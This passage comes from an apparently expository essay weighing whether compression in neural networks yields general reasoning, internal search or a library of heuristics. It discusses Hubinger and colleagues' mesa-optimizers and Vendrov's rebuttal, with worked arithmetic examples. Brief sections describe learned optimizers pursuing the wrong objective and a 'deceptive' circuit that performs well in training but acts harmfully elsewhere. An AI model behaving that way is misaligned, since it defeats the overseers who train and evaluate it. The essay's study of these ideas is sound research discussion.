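which measures the structure that the two files share. For example, let $X$ be a textbook that explains column addition and $Y$ a list of a million solved sums. If one compresses the files separately, the program for $Y$ has to contain its own method of adding. If one compresses them together, a single copy of the method will do.

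Sutskever also explained why the shortest program makes the best use of $X$. Any other compressor can be written as a program, and that program followed by its compressed file is a description of the data, so the shortest description can't be longer. No real system can search all programs, but he suggested that neural networks do something similar on a small scale. A network is a little computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, searches among the programs that computer can run by adjusting the parameters a little at a time. On this view, a larger network better approximates the ideal compressor.

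He said one can see this "if you squint hard enough", and he accepted that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT models can be explained without mentioning compression. His main evidence was a 2020 model that predicted images pixel by pixel and learned features that were useful for classifying them. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A supporter of the theory could reply that these networks are still poor approximations to the ideal compressor, but this is hard to test because nobody has measured how far they are from it.

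Even if the theory is right, the shared structure need not be a method of reasoning. Two English files share spelling, vocabulary and many facts, and a compressor can save bits by using any of these, just as it can by using column addition.

Delétang and colleagues added Llama 2's parameters to the size of its compressed Wikipedia file. The FAQ of the Human Knowledge Compression Contest describes a way to avoid storing the trained parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks, which a short piece of code can specify. Both train on the text sent so far and predict the next piece, and the sender transmits only the bits needed to correct the prediction. A learner that merely memorizes does badly because it has to predict each piece before seeing it. The archive can be short even if the trained network is enormous, so a good score of this kind doesn't imply a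 shortage of parameters.

### Compost heaps and atom bombs

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that a network fits so much information into its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) by finding what different things have in common. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, he recalls asking the language model GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton thinks the model has understood both as chain reactions and uses this understanding "to compress all that information into its weights". He expects it has found hundreds of analogies that people have missed.

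He contrasts this with old autocomplete programs, which stored three-word sequences and how often each occurred. To predict the first word of an answer, he says, a system has to understand the question. He also describes training a network to recognize handwritten digits with wrong labels on half of the training images. The network's error rate on the digits fell to 5% or less. Compression is a natural explanation, because a short rule can capture the pattern in the correct labels, while wrong labels chosen at random would have to be stored one by one.

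The compost answer is weaker evidence, because the training data may have contained the comparison, and a correct answer doesn't show how the network stores it. Hinton's examples also fit a heuristic library quite well. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), a host suggested that an image recognizer was just using a lookup table. Hinton answered that a network doesn't literally remember its data, but finds regularities and applies them to new cases, so it could recognize a unicorn without having seen one. He then explained how he would build a bird detector by hand. Some units would respond to edges, others to pairs of edges that might form a beak, and others to a possible eye near a possible beak. A final unit would add up the votes. He pointed out that the "beak" could equally be an arrowhead. Each unit is therefore a heuristic in the sense used here, and the detector is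 not a lookup table.

### What a short rule guarantees

Sutskever began his talk with the theory of supervised learning, where the examples come with right answers and "three lines of math" show when learning must succeed. For rules that fit every example, Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a result of this kind in 1987, which is often called the Occam bound. It holds for any code for writing down rules, provided that one chooses the code before seeing the data. The proof is short:

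1. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it is right on $m$ independent examples is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. There are at most $2^b$ rules of $b$ bits. So the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is at most $2^b e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. Set this chance equal to a small number $d$ and solve for $\varepsilon$.

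The result is that, with probability at least $1-d$, every rule of $b$ bits that fits all $m$ examples has an error rate of at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{m}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and $d = 0.01$, the top of the fraction is $693 + 4.6$, and the error rate is at most 0.7%. Here are some other cases with the same $d$:

| Rule that fits every example | Bits | Examples | Error rate at most |
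|---|---|---|---|
| A short rule | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.7% |
| A library of 500 heuristics at 100 bits each | 50,000 | 100,000 | 35% |
| The same library | 50,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.35% |
| The table of sums up to 999 | 11,000,000 | 100,000 | no guarantee (the formula gives 76, or 7,600%) |

Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.7% for the table would take about a billion examples, although there are only a million different sums. A table filled in from 100,000 random examples covers less than a tenth of the sums. A complete table is never wrong, so a missing guarantee doesn't mean that a rule will fail.

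This is probably the most solid result in favour of compression. It shows that a short description that fits enough data has to be right about most new data of the same kind, and it holds for real systems with finite data. It applies equally to a heuristic library and a general algorithm, since the formula includes the length of the description but not its content. The library in the table has a better guarantee with 10 million examples than the short rule has with 100,000.

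The guarantee also applies, at least roughly, to large language models. For rules that make some mistakes in training, a version of it limits the gap between the error rates on training data and new data to about $\sqrt{b \ln 2 / 2m}$, where $b$ is the length of the rule in bits and $m$ is the number of training examples. For the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues cite, with 32 gigabytes of parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this is about 8 percentage points. The tokens in a text aren't independent, so the true guarantee is weaker. But the calculation depends on the model only through its file size, so the result would be the same if the file held nothing but heuristics.

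Sutskever stressed that the guarantee requires the training and test data to come from the same distribution. Column addition and a version that discards every digit beyond the thousands are both short rules, and they agree on all sums of numbers up to 999. After training on such sums, both have the same guarantee, but the second rule gives 3,000 for 6,000 + 7,000. Even within the same distribution, a model with an error rate of 0.35% could fail every problem of a kind that makes up one input in 300, and unfamiliar problems that call for reasoning may well be that rare. The best reply is to train on more varied data. Marty and colleagues calculate that more diverse training environments reduce the number of examples an ideal compressor needs before it abandons a shortcut.

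### Solving puzzles by compressing them

The claim also has some experimental support. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve visual reasoning puzzles by compression alone. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one pixel to the right", and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

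Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything allowed in the missing grid. The program contains a neural network that turns random numbers into coloured grids. One string of bits steers the random numbers, and another corrects the network's errors on the known grids. Training shortens the two strings together, much like the two-part code in the first section. The system takes its answer from what the network prints in the missing grid.

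The network has 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle untrained. It solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes for each. An ordinary image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75%. This result supports the idea that a short description can pick out a sensible rule from a handful of examples.

Compression doesn't fully explain the result, however. Liao and Gu built a good deal of knowledge about the puzzles into the network. For example, its behaviour doesn't depend on the choice of colours or the orientation of the grid, and it has special operations for shifting patterns by one pixel. The quantity they minimize also leaves out the weights, so it only approximates the length of the program. They list a brute-force search through hand-written rules that solved 40% of a different, private set of puzzles, and systems built on large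 language models had reached 87.5%.

### Identical, sufficient or necessary

The slogan that compression is intelligence could mean that the two are identical, that compression is sufficient for intelligence, or that it is necessary. People often switch between these meanings.

Compression and intelligence are not identical, at least by Hutter's own definitions. The FAQ of his Human Knowledge Compression Contest names two key concepts, compression and utility maximization, and AIXI has a planner as well as a predictor. An agent that knows exactly how the two coins are biased but guesses at random is right a third of the time, whereas the best guess could be right 81% of the time. Legg and Hutter also describe a complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing scores as well there as a perfect compressor.

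A defender could reply that the planner contains no knowledge. It is the same few lines of code in every environment, so nearly all the bits are in the compressor. But those lines have to compare every possible sequence of actions, and with four actions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion.

Another possible reply is that a text predictor can rely on planning already done by the people who wrote the text. Mahoney's formula lets any predictor answer questions, including what a good doctor would do next. This works for problems like those people have written about, but for new kinds of problems the system still needs a way to work out what to do.

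Compression is sufficient for intelligence in the ideal case, if one adds the planner and allows unlimited computation. That case is very far from practice because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Mahoney reports that a version of AIXI with time bound $t$ and size bound $l$ takes time proportional to $t \cdot 2^l$, and for $l = 1{,}000$ the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. In his FAQ, Hutter considers penalizing programs by one bit for each doubling of their running time. Running for 30 days instead of one second would then add only 21 bits, so he concedes that the penalty would have to be much stronger in practice. His contest sets a fixed limit on running time instead.

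Hutter's best argument about real compressors is that once the easy patterns are used up, compressing further requires more knowledge. His FAQ shows a passage about markup languages with twelve words missing. A program that only matches strings could guess "HTML" and "XML" before "documents". Guessing "represented" requires some grammar, guessing "two" requires the idea of counting, and an expert could guess "SGML". The argument seems right, but the example is equally consistent with a library that grows by one rule for each kind of gap. Hutter and Mahoney both address the objection that people could write such rules by hand, and reply that programs which learn the rules from data will do better. That may be true, but the learned rules could still each cover only one kind of gap. The same FAQ describes the best existing compressors as "messy combinations of many ideas".

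Compression is not strictly necessary either. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that the universal intelligence measure "places no restrictions on the internal workings of the agent". A giant table of good responses, like the one Block imagined, would therefore get an excellent score without compressing anything. Step 3 rules out the table for a system of realistic size, but a library of 50,000 bits would satisfy that step.

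## The claim that compression produces internal search

A library of heuristics can satisfy step 3 of the argument, so step 4 needs a reason why stronger compression would turn the library into something more like a reasoner. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a program that searches for good actions can be much shorter than a list of the actions it chooses, so a learner under pressure to compress may come to contain a search.

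Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns how the system works, which its behaviour may not reveal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, for most trained networks, the training method searched through possible parameter values and the network only applies the result. But a network could also run a planning algorithm of its own, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

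### A maze and its solver

Suppose the task is to output a path through a maze given as input, and the training data contain only one maze. One program stores the route turn by turn. If the route passes 10,000 forks with two exits each, storing it takes 10,000 bits. Another program reads the maze and tries paths until one reaches the exit. A simple version might need 300 characters of code, or 2,400 bits, regardless of the maze's size. A training method with a strong enough preference for short programs would therefore produce the second program, which would also work on mazes outside the training data.

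Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary a great deal but the overall structure stays the same. Chess, Go and shogi have an enormous number of possible positions, yet one strategy, heuristic-guided tree search, works well in all of them. A classifier trained on random noise is the opposite case, since the noise has no structure to compress.

The maze example assumes that the shortest general solver is a search, which isn't always true. The rule "keep one hand on the wall" gets through any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, though often by a roundabout route. The rule is very short and never compares paths. In a maze with detached walls it can lead in circles, so it is only a heuristic there. If the training maze had no detached walls, compression pressure could well favour the rule over the search.

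Even when the shortest program is a search, brevity doesn't guarantee the right objective. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger describes a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a model that had learned to reach the exit and one that had learned to reach the arrow would go to different places. Both objectives are short and fit the training data perfectly.

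### Choosing in advance or on the spot

The same paper has another argument for internal search, which doesn't depend on description length. It measures optimization power by how many times a process can halve the set of options, so choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's behaviour, or the network can do it on the spot once it sees the situation. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model with four quantities:

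- $N$ is the number of different situations, or instances, that the environment can present.
- $P$ is the optimization power in bits that training can apply in total. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the trained network applies by itself to each instance.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to produce a network capable of $x$ bits.

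The rest of the training power, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly. The model assumes that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, so training has to divide this power among all $N$ instances. The network's own search takes place after it has seen the instance, so all $x$ bits go to that one. The best amount of search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right],$$

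that is, the value of $x$ for which the sum in brackets is largest. It can't exceed the point where $f(x)$ uses up all of $P$.

Take $P = 1{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. Adding a little to $x$ gains one bit of search per bit and loses $2x/N$ bits of tuning, so the two balance at $x^* = N/2$:

| Instances ($N$) | Best search ($x^*$) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
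|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

Search adds little to the total with 10 instances, but with 60 it almost doubles the total and accounts for nearly all of it. Beyond about 63 instances, the whole budget goes into building the searcher, and $x$ stays at $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that each instance needs a distinct policy. Suppose instead that the 60 instances fall into ten groups of six, and the same policy succeeds throughout a group. Tuning for one instance then helps the other five, so the effective $N$ is 10 and the best $x$ falls back to 5. Such sharing is common. In the addition example from the first section, each of the 100 rules about last digits applies to 100 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is somewhat vague, since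 one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They also say the model has "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

Another simplification is to ignore the computation that search takes when the network runs, except in a footnote that puts some maximum on $x$. A network that tries options one at a time and picks the best would need about a billion candidates for 30 bits. If it could only try 1,000, $x$ would be at most 10. With 60 instances, the total would then be 25 bits, which is more than the 16.7 without search but well below the 31.7 with 30 bits of search.

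In this model, longer training on the same situations makes search less important. With $P = 100{,}000$ and 60 instances, the best $x$ is still 30, but each instance now gets about 1,650 bits of tuning, so search contributes less than 2% of the total. Broad competence would lead to search only if the variety of situations grew faster than the training available to cover them, after allowing for whatever the situations have in common.

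### Where the paper expects no search

Hubinger and colleagues describe search as a tendency that depends on the task and the training method. A few simple rules give perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network can master it without learning to search. More importantly, developers of many systems use far more computation to train a model than to run it. It then seems generally better to do the work during training and produce a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". Chess and Go were exceptions, because the best programs of the time used a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play chess well without one would plausibly have to learn something similar, and researchers have since found signs of look-ahead in chess networks.

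The paper also considers whether training could produce a search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach one only by a path on which nearly every step improves performance. Half of a search algorithm may be useless, in which case no such path exists unless its parts are useful for something else.

A penalty on running time also works against search, because it favors networks that learn useful heuristics during training and so don't have to calculate them each time they run. Penalties on length and on time therefore have opposite effects on search.

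One argument for internal search is especially relevant to language models. People make plans and choose between them, so a system that predicts their behaviour may have to reason about search, and could then reuse that machinery for its own search. The paper adds that this may help even on tasks that don't mention people, as long as people produced the data.

### Short programs and fast programs

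In a well-known reply, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (August 2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that search looks attractive mainly because description length doesn't measure computation. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten names and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty.

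Subtraction shows the same trade-off. Suppose a program can already add, and now has to subtract one number from another that is at least as large, with both below 1,000:

| Method | Length | Work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Try 0, 1, 2 and so on until adding the smaller number gives the larger | A few extra instructions | Up to 1,000 additions |
| Column subtraction with borrowing | A short procedure and a table of digits | Three columns |
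| A table of every difference | 500,500 entries, or about 5 million bits | One lookup |

The first method is an internal search, since it generates candidates and tests them. It is probably the best method if only length matters, while the table is best if only speed matters. People learn the column method, which is a compromise between the two.

Vendrov compares how human programmers and deep learning find programs. Human programmers usually want a short program that solves the problem exactly, because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, starts with a fixed amount of computation. He imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within that budget.

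Vendrov's figures give the network 5 billion operations per answer. If scoring one candidate took a million, the network could score 5,000 candidates, which gives about 12 bits of optimization power, but it would have no operations left for proposing good ones. A network without search could use all 5 billion on a single well-informed guess. Vendrov concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe, though he adds that nobody really knows what kind of programs it does produce.

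A fixed budget differs from a penalty on time, however. A network runs all its layers whether or not the answer needs them, so a search that fits into spare layers takes no extra time. Vendrov's argument is strongest when the network is short of computation and some heuristic can make better use of it. He accepts that domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, may offer no shortcut, and that a bias towards simplicity could then be enough to produce search. Mazes are therefore a rather favourable example for Hubinger and colleagues.

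Vendrov's conclusion applies only to search. He thinks gradient descent might well produce more elaborate systems that work like a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. He also notes that the usual analogy with human evolution may mislead, because a genome has to encode the plan of a brain in a small number of bits, whereas modern networks have very many parameters.

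### What counts as search

Much of the dispute that followed was about definitions. For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. Gradient descent and A*, a standard route-finding method, are central examples because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. Human problem solvers may consider only a few dozen, so he calls their thinking "not very search-like".

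John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that this is a poor description of how people or good algorithms find plans. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores, so the location can wait, but the person's calendar is full, so they first look for a free slot. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the slot should be at the end of the day. The person has ruled out most possible plans without ever listing them. Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output, as something that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it.

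He gives reasons to think that such a process could be efficient as well as short:

- Ignoring some of a problem's constraints gives a heuristic for the full problem. Someone who ignores the walls of a maze gets a straight line to the exit, so it makes sense to explore first in the directions that bring the exit closer.
- Heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person with little free time should begin with the calendar whether they are planning a holiday, a workout or a meeting.
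- Searches contain smaller searches. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and the program that finds the whole route can also find each part. One search procedure that accepts any goal is therefore shorter than several with fixed goals.

Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong argument for expecting something like A*, and said the post had substantially changed his mind. He thought the point about smaller searches applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. He didn't concede that training favours short descriptions.

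Wentworth's definition may be too broad. Vendrov pointed out that it appears to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by direct calculation and never considers a wrong answer. Another commenter thought it covered lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. A later post, *Searching for Search*, concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that the usual examples may be a small part of what networks could learn.

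The definition of search changes what the compression argument has to prove. On Wentworth's definition, a system with internal search already has a large part of general reasoning, so showing that compression produces search would establish most of step 4. But this is harder to show, because a short program that compares candidates for one task, such as the subtraction program above, wouldn't qualify. On Vendrov's definition, that program clearly counts as search, but it involves no reasoning about new kinds of problem.

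### Whether training favours short programs

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger explains why he puts so much weight on simplicity. A network that searches and a network with a bunch of heuristics may give identical outputs on all the training data, so the outcome depends on which one the training method tends to find. The compression argument holds only if the method tends to favour networks with short descriptions.

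The large number of parameters in modern networks seems to be a problem for this view. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) replies that larger networks can be simpler. His evidence is double descent, an experimental pattern in which, among networks that fit all their training data, larger ones often make fewer errors on new data. If the training method is biased towards simple functions, he argues, the larger networks must be doing better because they found simpler functions. He suspects that their "essential complexity" is lower, though he doesn't claim that their weights have a shorter description, since the weights contain a lot of noise.

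A commenter, John Maxwell, objected that "simple" can mean smooth as well as short, and that a function with a short description need not be smooth. A tall square wave jumps abruptly between two values but takes only a line to describe. Regularization usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights (the square of the L2 norm), which can favor a function that takes longer to describe. Suppose two inputs always carry the same number, and the output should equal that number. A network could use one input with a weight of 1, or both with weights of 0.5. The first is easier to describe, but the second has a lower penalty, $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ instead of 1. Maxwell adds that even if search programs and the functions that training finds are both compressible, they may be different compressible functions, just as cats and dogs are different animals but both mammals.

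Wentworth supports the link between compression and search with an argument about volume. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to take any value, so it occupies a larger share of all possible parameter settings and training is more likely to find it. If each parameter a policy needs must lie within a particular 1/256 of its range, a policy that needs 900 parameters takes up $2^{800}$ times as much of the space as one that needs 1,000.

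Vendrov doubted that much of this freedom exists in practice. If it did, he said, developers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they seemed able to shrink models only to about half before performance dropped dramatically. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that leaving half of all directions free would make a solution much easier to find. He also offered some mathematics suggesting that, in networks with spare parameters, solutions built from fewer independent features occupy more of parameter space. That would make the two kinds of simplicity related, though he wasn't sure that the resulting measure was Kolmogorov complexity.

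Maxwell and Vendrov seem right that the link needs its own argument. A preference for smooth functions or small weights may often lead to short programs, but Hubinger and colleagues need the stronger claim that it leads specifically to short programs that search.

### The smallest circuit

Pressure for fast programs might prevent search, even if pressure for short ones encourages it. Hubinger and colleagues offer a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. If the conjecture is true, a strong penalty on computation might keep hidden searches out of trained systems.

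Hubinger later argued that even the smallest circuit may be unsafe. In Vendrov's summary, if the smallest circuit for some tasks performs search, then one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, meaning that it does well in training but behaves harmfully elsewhere. The construction uses tasks such as "classify this photograph in the same way as these labelled examples", with different examples each time. The smallest circuit that handles all of them may learn from the examples, which amounts to searching through possible classifiers. For some set of examples, the classifier it finds may be deceptive. Combining all the tasks into one gives a task whose smallest circuit contains the same search and the same flaw.

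An ideal fast program has no need to search if the only reason for searching is that nobody knows the answers in advance, because it can have the results built in. Without a penalty on length, a lookup table is a serious alternative to search. An ordinary computer can fetch an entry from a very large table almost as quickly as from a small one. If the tasks are too varied for a single table, a program could identify the type of task and then apply a stored method for it, which is close to a heuristic library.

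Lookup tables do worse as circuits than as fast programs, because stored answers need gates. The table of sums of two numbers up to 999 holds 11 million bits, while a circuit that adds them digit by digit in binary needs only about 50 gates. But this circuit doesn't search either. Compression is more likely to produce search on problems such as finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where no list could cover all the functions and moving downhill step by step is hard to beat.

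Vendrov doesn't accept that the condition holds for modern tasks and networks. He also points out that gradient descent favours a low L2 norm with computation and memory fixed, rather than the smallest circuit. Arguments about the shortest program and the smallest circuit therefore both describe an idealized learner.

### Loops, and models that read their own output

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post from 2025, makes a more specific objection. Search algorithms are short in a programming language because they can repeat the same instructions. An ordinary feed-forward network uses each weight only once per input, so every round of a loop needs its own weights. The post calls the 2019 paper's failure to consider this "a critical oversight".

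This can reverse the result of the maze example. A simple search spreads out from the entrance one fork at a time, so a route with 10,000 forks takes at least 10,000 rounds. If a feed-forward network needed 2,400 bits of weights for each round, the solver would take up 24 million bits, while the stored route would still take up 10,000 bits. A cleverer parallel method needs fewer rounds but much more work in each. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, apply the same weights to every token in parallel. But within one pass, a step that depends on the previous step's result has to happen in a later layer with different weights.

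The post also argues that gradient descent adjusts each parameter as if the others stayed the same, so it would be a big coincidence if many of them came together to form a loop. This is too strong, because gradient descent changes all the parameters at every step and each step takes account of the previous changes, so layers can gradually adapt to each other. The post's author briefly thought that a paper on small transformers had refuted the whole argument. In that paper, simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular kinds of problems learned to carry out a variant of gradient descent. The author later decided that the case was too special to matter. It does show that training can find at least one step of an optimization algorithm, but not that it can find the longer loops the post considers unlikely.

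The objection about loops has an exception, which the post mentions for recurrent networks. It also covers any model that reads its own output, because such a model can use its weights many times. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering produces one token, adds it to the input and runs again with the same weights. With Vendrov's 50 steps per pass, 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 500,000 sequential steps. The model needs only one copy of whatever makes it propose an approach, check it and go back if it fails, so the search again has a short description. Hubinger and colleagues expected something like this in 2019, when they wrote that being able to save and recall information favours search because it gives the system more time to finish its computation. Vendrov's remark that smaller searches help only in recurrent networks has the same exception.

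Compression may not be what makes these models search. They learned from text in which people try things and correct themselves, and many receive further training that rewards right answers, so they may search because trying several approaches works better. That explanation is closer to the toy model, where search is favored because it adapts to each instance, than to the maze example, where it is favored because it is short. Much of this search is also written out, and developers can read at least some of it, while the 2019 paper was about searches hidden inside the network.

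The separate steps may still come from heuristics. An early commenter on Vendrov's post asked why a network had to be either pure search or no search at all. The commenter expected a network to learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search much more efficiently.

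## The claim that a compressed library of heuristics is enough

Heuristics can also work together without guiding a search, as the rules for adding two-digit numbers did in the first section. People who think a library is enough accept that a broadly competent system has to compress what it knows, but not that it has to compress so far that it becomes a general reasoner.

### Three hundred rules for a million sums

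The library in the first section looked at the size of each number separately, and it needed about 40,000 rules to add numbers up to 999. Rules about the size of the sum do far better:

- One hundred rules cover the last digits, as before.
- Two hundred rules cover the size of the sum in blocks of ten, from 0–9 to 1,990–1,999. One of them responds whenever the sum lies between 850 and 859, and promotes those ten answers.

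For 347 + 508, the last-digit rule allows only numbers that end in 5 and the range rule allows only 850 to 859, so the answer is 855. Every block of ten contains each last digit exactly once, so one rule of each kind always determines the answer. Three hundred rules can therefore replace a table with a million entries. At 100 bits per rule, they need 30,000 bits, while the table needs 11 million. Real models contain rules of this kind. For example, Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180.

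The library also works well when space is short. If a learner has room for only half of the range rules, it should keep the hundred for sums from 500 to 1,499, because many more pairs of numbers have a sum near the middle than near either end. The 200 rules left in the library still give the exact answer for three quarters of all pairs.

### When the numbers get longer

The last-digit rules work for numbers of any length, but the range rules multiply:

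| Largest number | Entries in a table | Last-digit rules | Range rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $10^4$ | 100 | 20 |
| 999 | $10^6$ | 100 | 200 |
| 9,999 | $10^8$ | 100 | 2,000 |
| 999,999 | $10^{12}$ | 100 | 200,000 |
| 9,999,999,999 | $10^{20}$ | 100 | $2 \times 10^9$ |

For ten-digit numbers, the library is about 50 billion times smaller than the table. But at 100 bits per rule it would still take up 25 gigabytes, most of the size of the 32-gigabyte language model from the first section, and it could only add. The column addition algorithm stays the same length however many digits the numbers have.

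So a library can be shorter than an algorithm over a bounded range, but the algorithm becomes shorter as the range grows. The range at which this happens depends on the length of the algorithm's instructions. If carrying took 5,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), the library would be shorter for two-digit numbers and longer for three-digit ones. A learner with space to spare could still keep the library for three-digit numbers, since nothing would force it to find the shortest method. The library is also faster, because all its rules can work at once, while carrying goes column by column.

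The two methods are less distinct than this suggests. A rule that responds when a sum lies between 850 and 859 must already include a rough addition. This is easy for a neural network, whose units multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. A network that represents 347 and 508 as quantities can get the approximate total in one operation and leave the last digit to the other rules. This fails for long numbers. Placing a ten-digit sum in the right block of ten requires a precision of one part in two billion, and the 16-bit number formats common in language models keep at most about three significant digits.

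Letting rules use each other's results also shrinks the library. For ten-digit numbers, 100 rules could handle the last column and 200 could handle each of the other nine, with one rule for each pair of digits with or without a carry. The total is 1,900 rules instead of two billion. Column addition shrinks the library further by using one set of 200 rules for every column. A library becomes more like an algorithm as its rules build on each other's results and get reused.

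### Ability as many separate skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar picture to everything a model can do. It tries to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. It hypothesizes that a network learns many separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. Some quanta help with far more text than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger network learns more of them.

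Suppose the $k$-th skill helps with a share of the text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, for some positive number $\alpha$, and that lacking a skill always costs the same number of bits where it would have helped. The loss after $n$ skills, $L_n$, is then the loss of a model with every skill, $L_\infty$, plus a cost proportional to the combined share of all the missing skills. Adding up those shares gives approximately

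$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

Many sudden improvements, each less important than the last, average out to a smooth curve.

To check that networks can learn in this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input had 100 random bits and a label that identified the subtask. The network had to work out whether three of those bits, chosen at random for each subtask, contained an even or odd number of 1s. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

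The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with $\alpha$ of about 0.083, but the largest model didn't fit. On most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which, if the hypothesis is right, suggests that a typical prediction draws on several skills. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Many groups had an intelligible theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, against a predicted 1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they suggest that skills may depend on one another.

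Later work has questioned both assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, which supports the hypothesis, but suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but reports that the 2023 model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, fits published results better in this respect, though it also fails in some cases. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent, and that the groups found afterwards often don't match skills a person would recognize.

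Dependence between skills seems to be the more serious problem. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task. Each feature may therefore bring little benefit until the others are in place. If so, usefulness alone can't determine the order of learning, and the library looks more like the 1,900 chained rules for addition than the 300 independent ones.

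The skill picture supports the library position because ability can keep growing without any change in kind. But a skill can itself be an algorithm, such as the arithmetic that Michaud and colleagues think a model needs to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =". The theory also allows a skill to be a general reasoner. A general reasoner would help with a great deal of text, so a model should learn it early. However, the theory assumes that all skills take up the same number of parameters. If a reasoner took up as much space as a million ordinary skills, a small network would do better with the ordinary skills, and the reasoner might be worth including only in a much larger network.

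### Many systems, each with its own parameters

A library of heuristics can be spread across many systems rather than held in one network. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that wide competence could come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do one kind of work, such as translation or engineering design. Drexler points out that organizations already divide up work to achieve things no individual could. People can learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because the two subjects have little to do with each other, and combining a chemist's daily work with an accountant's would bring little benefit.

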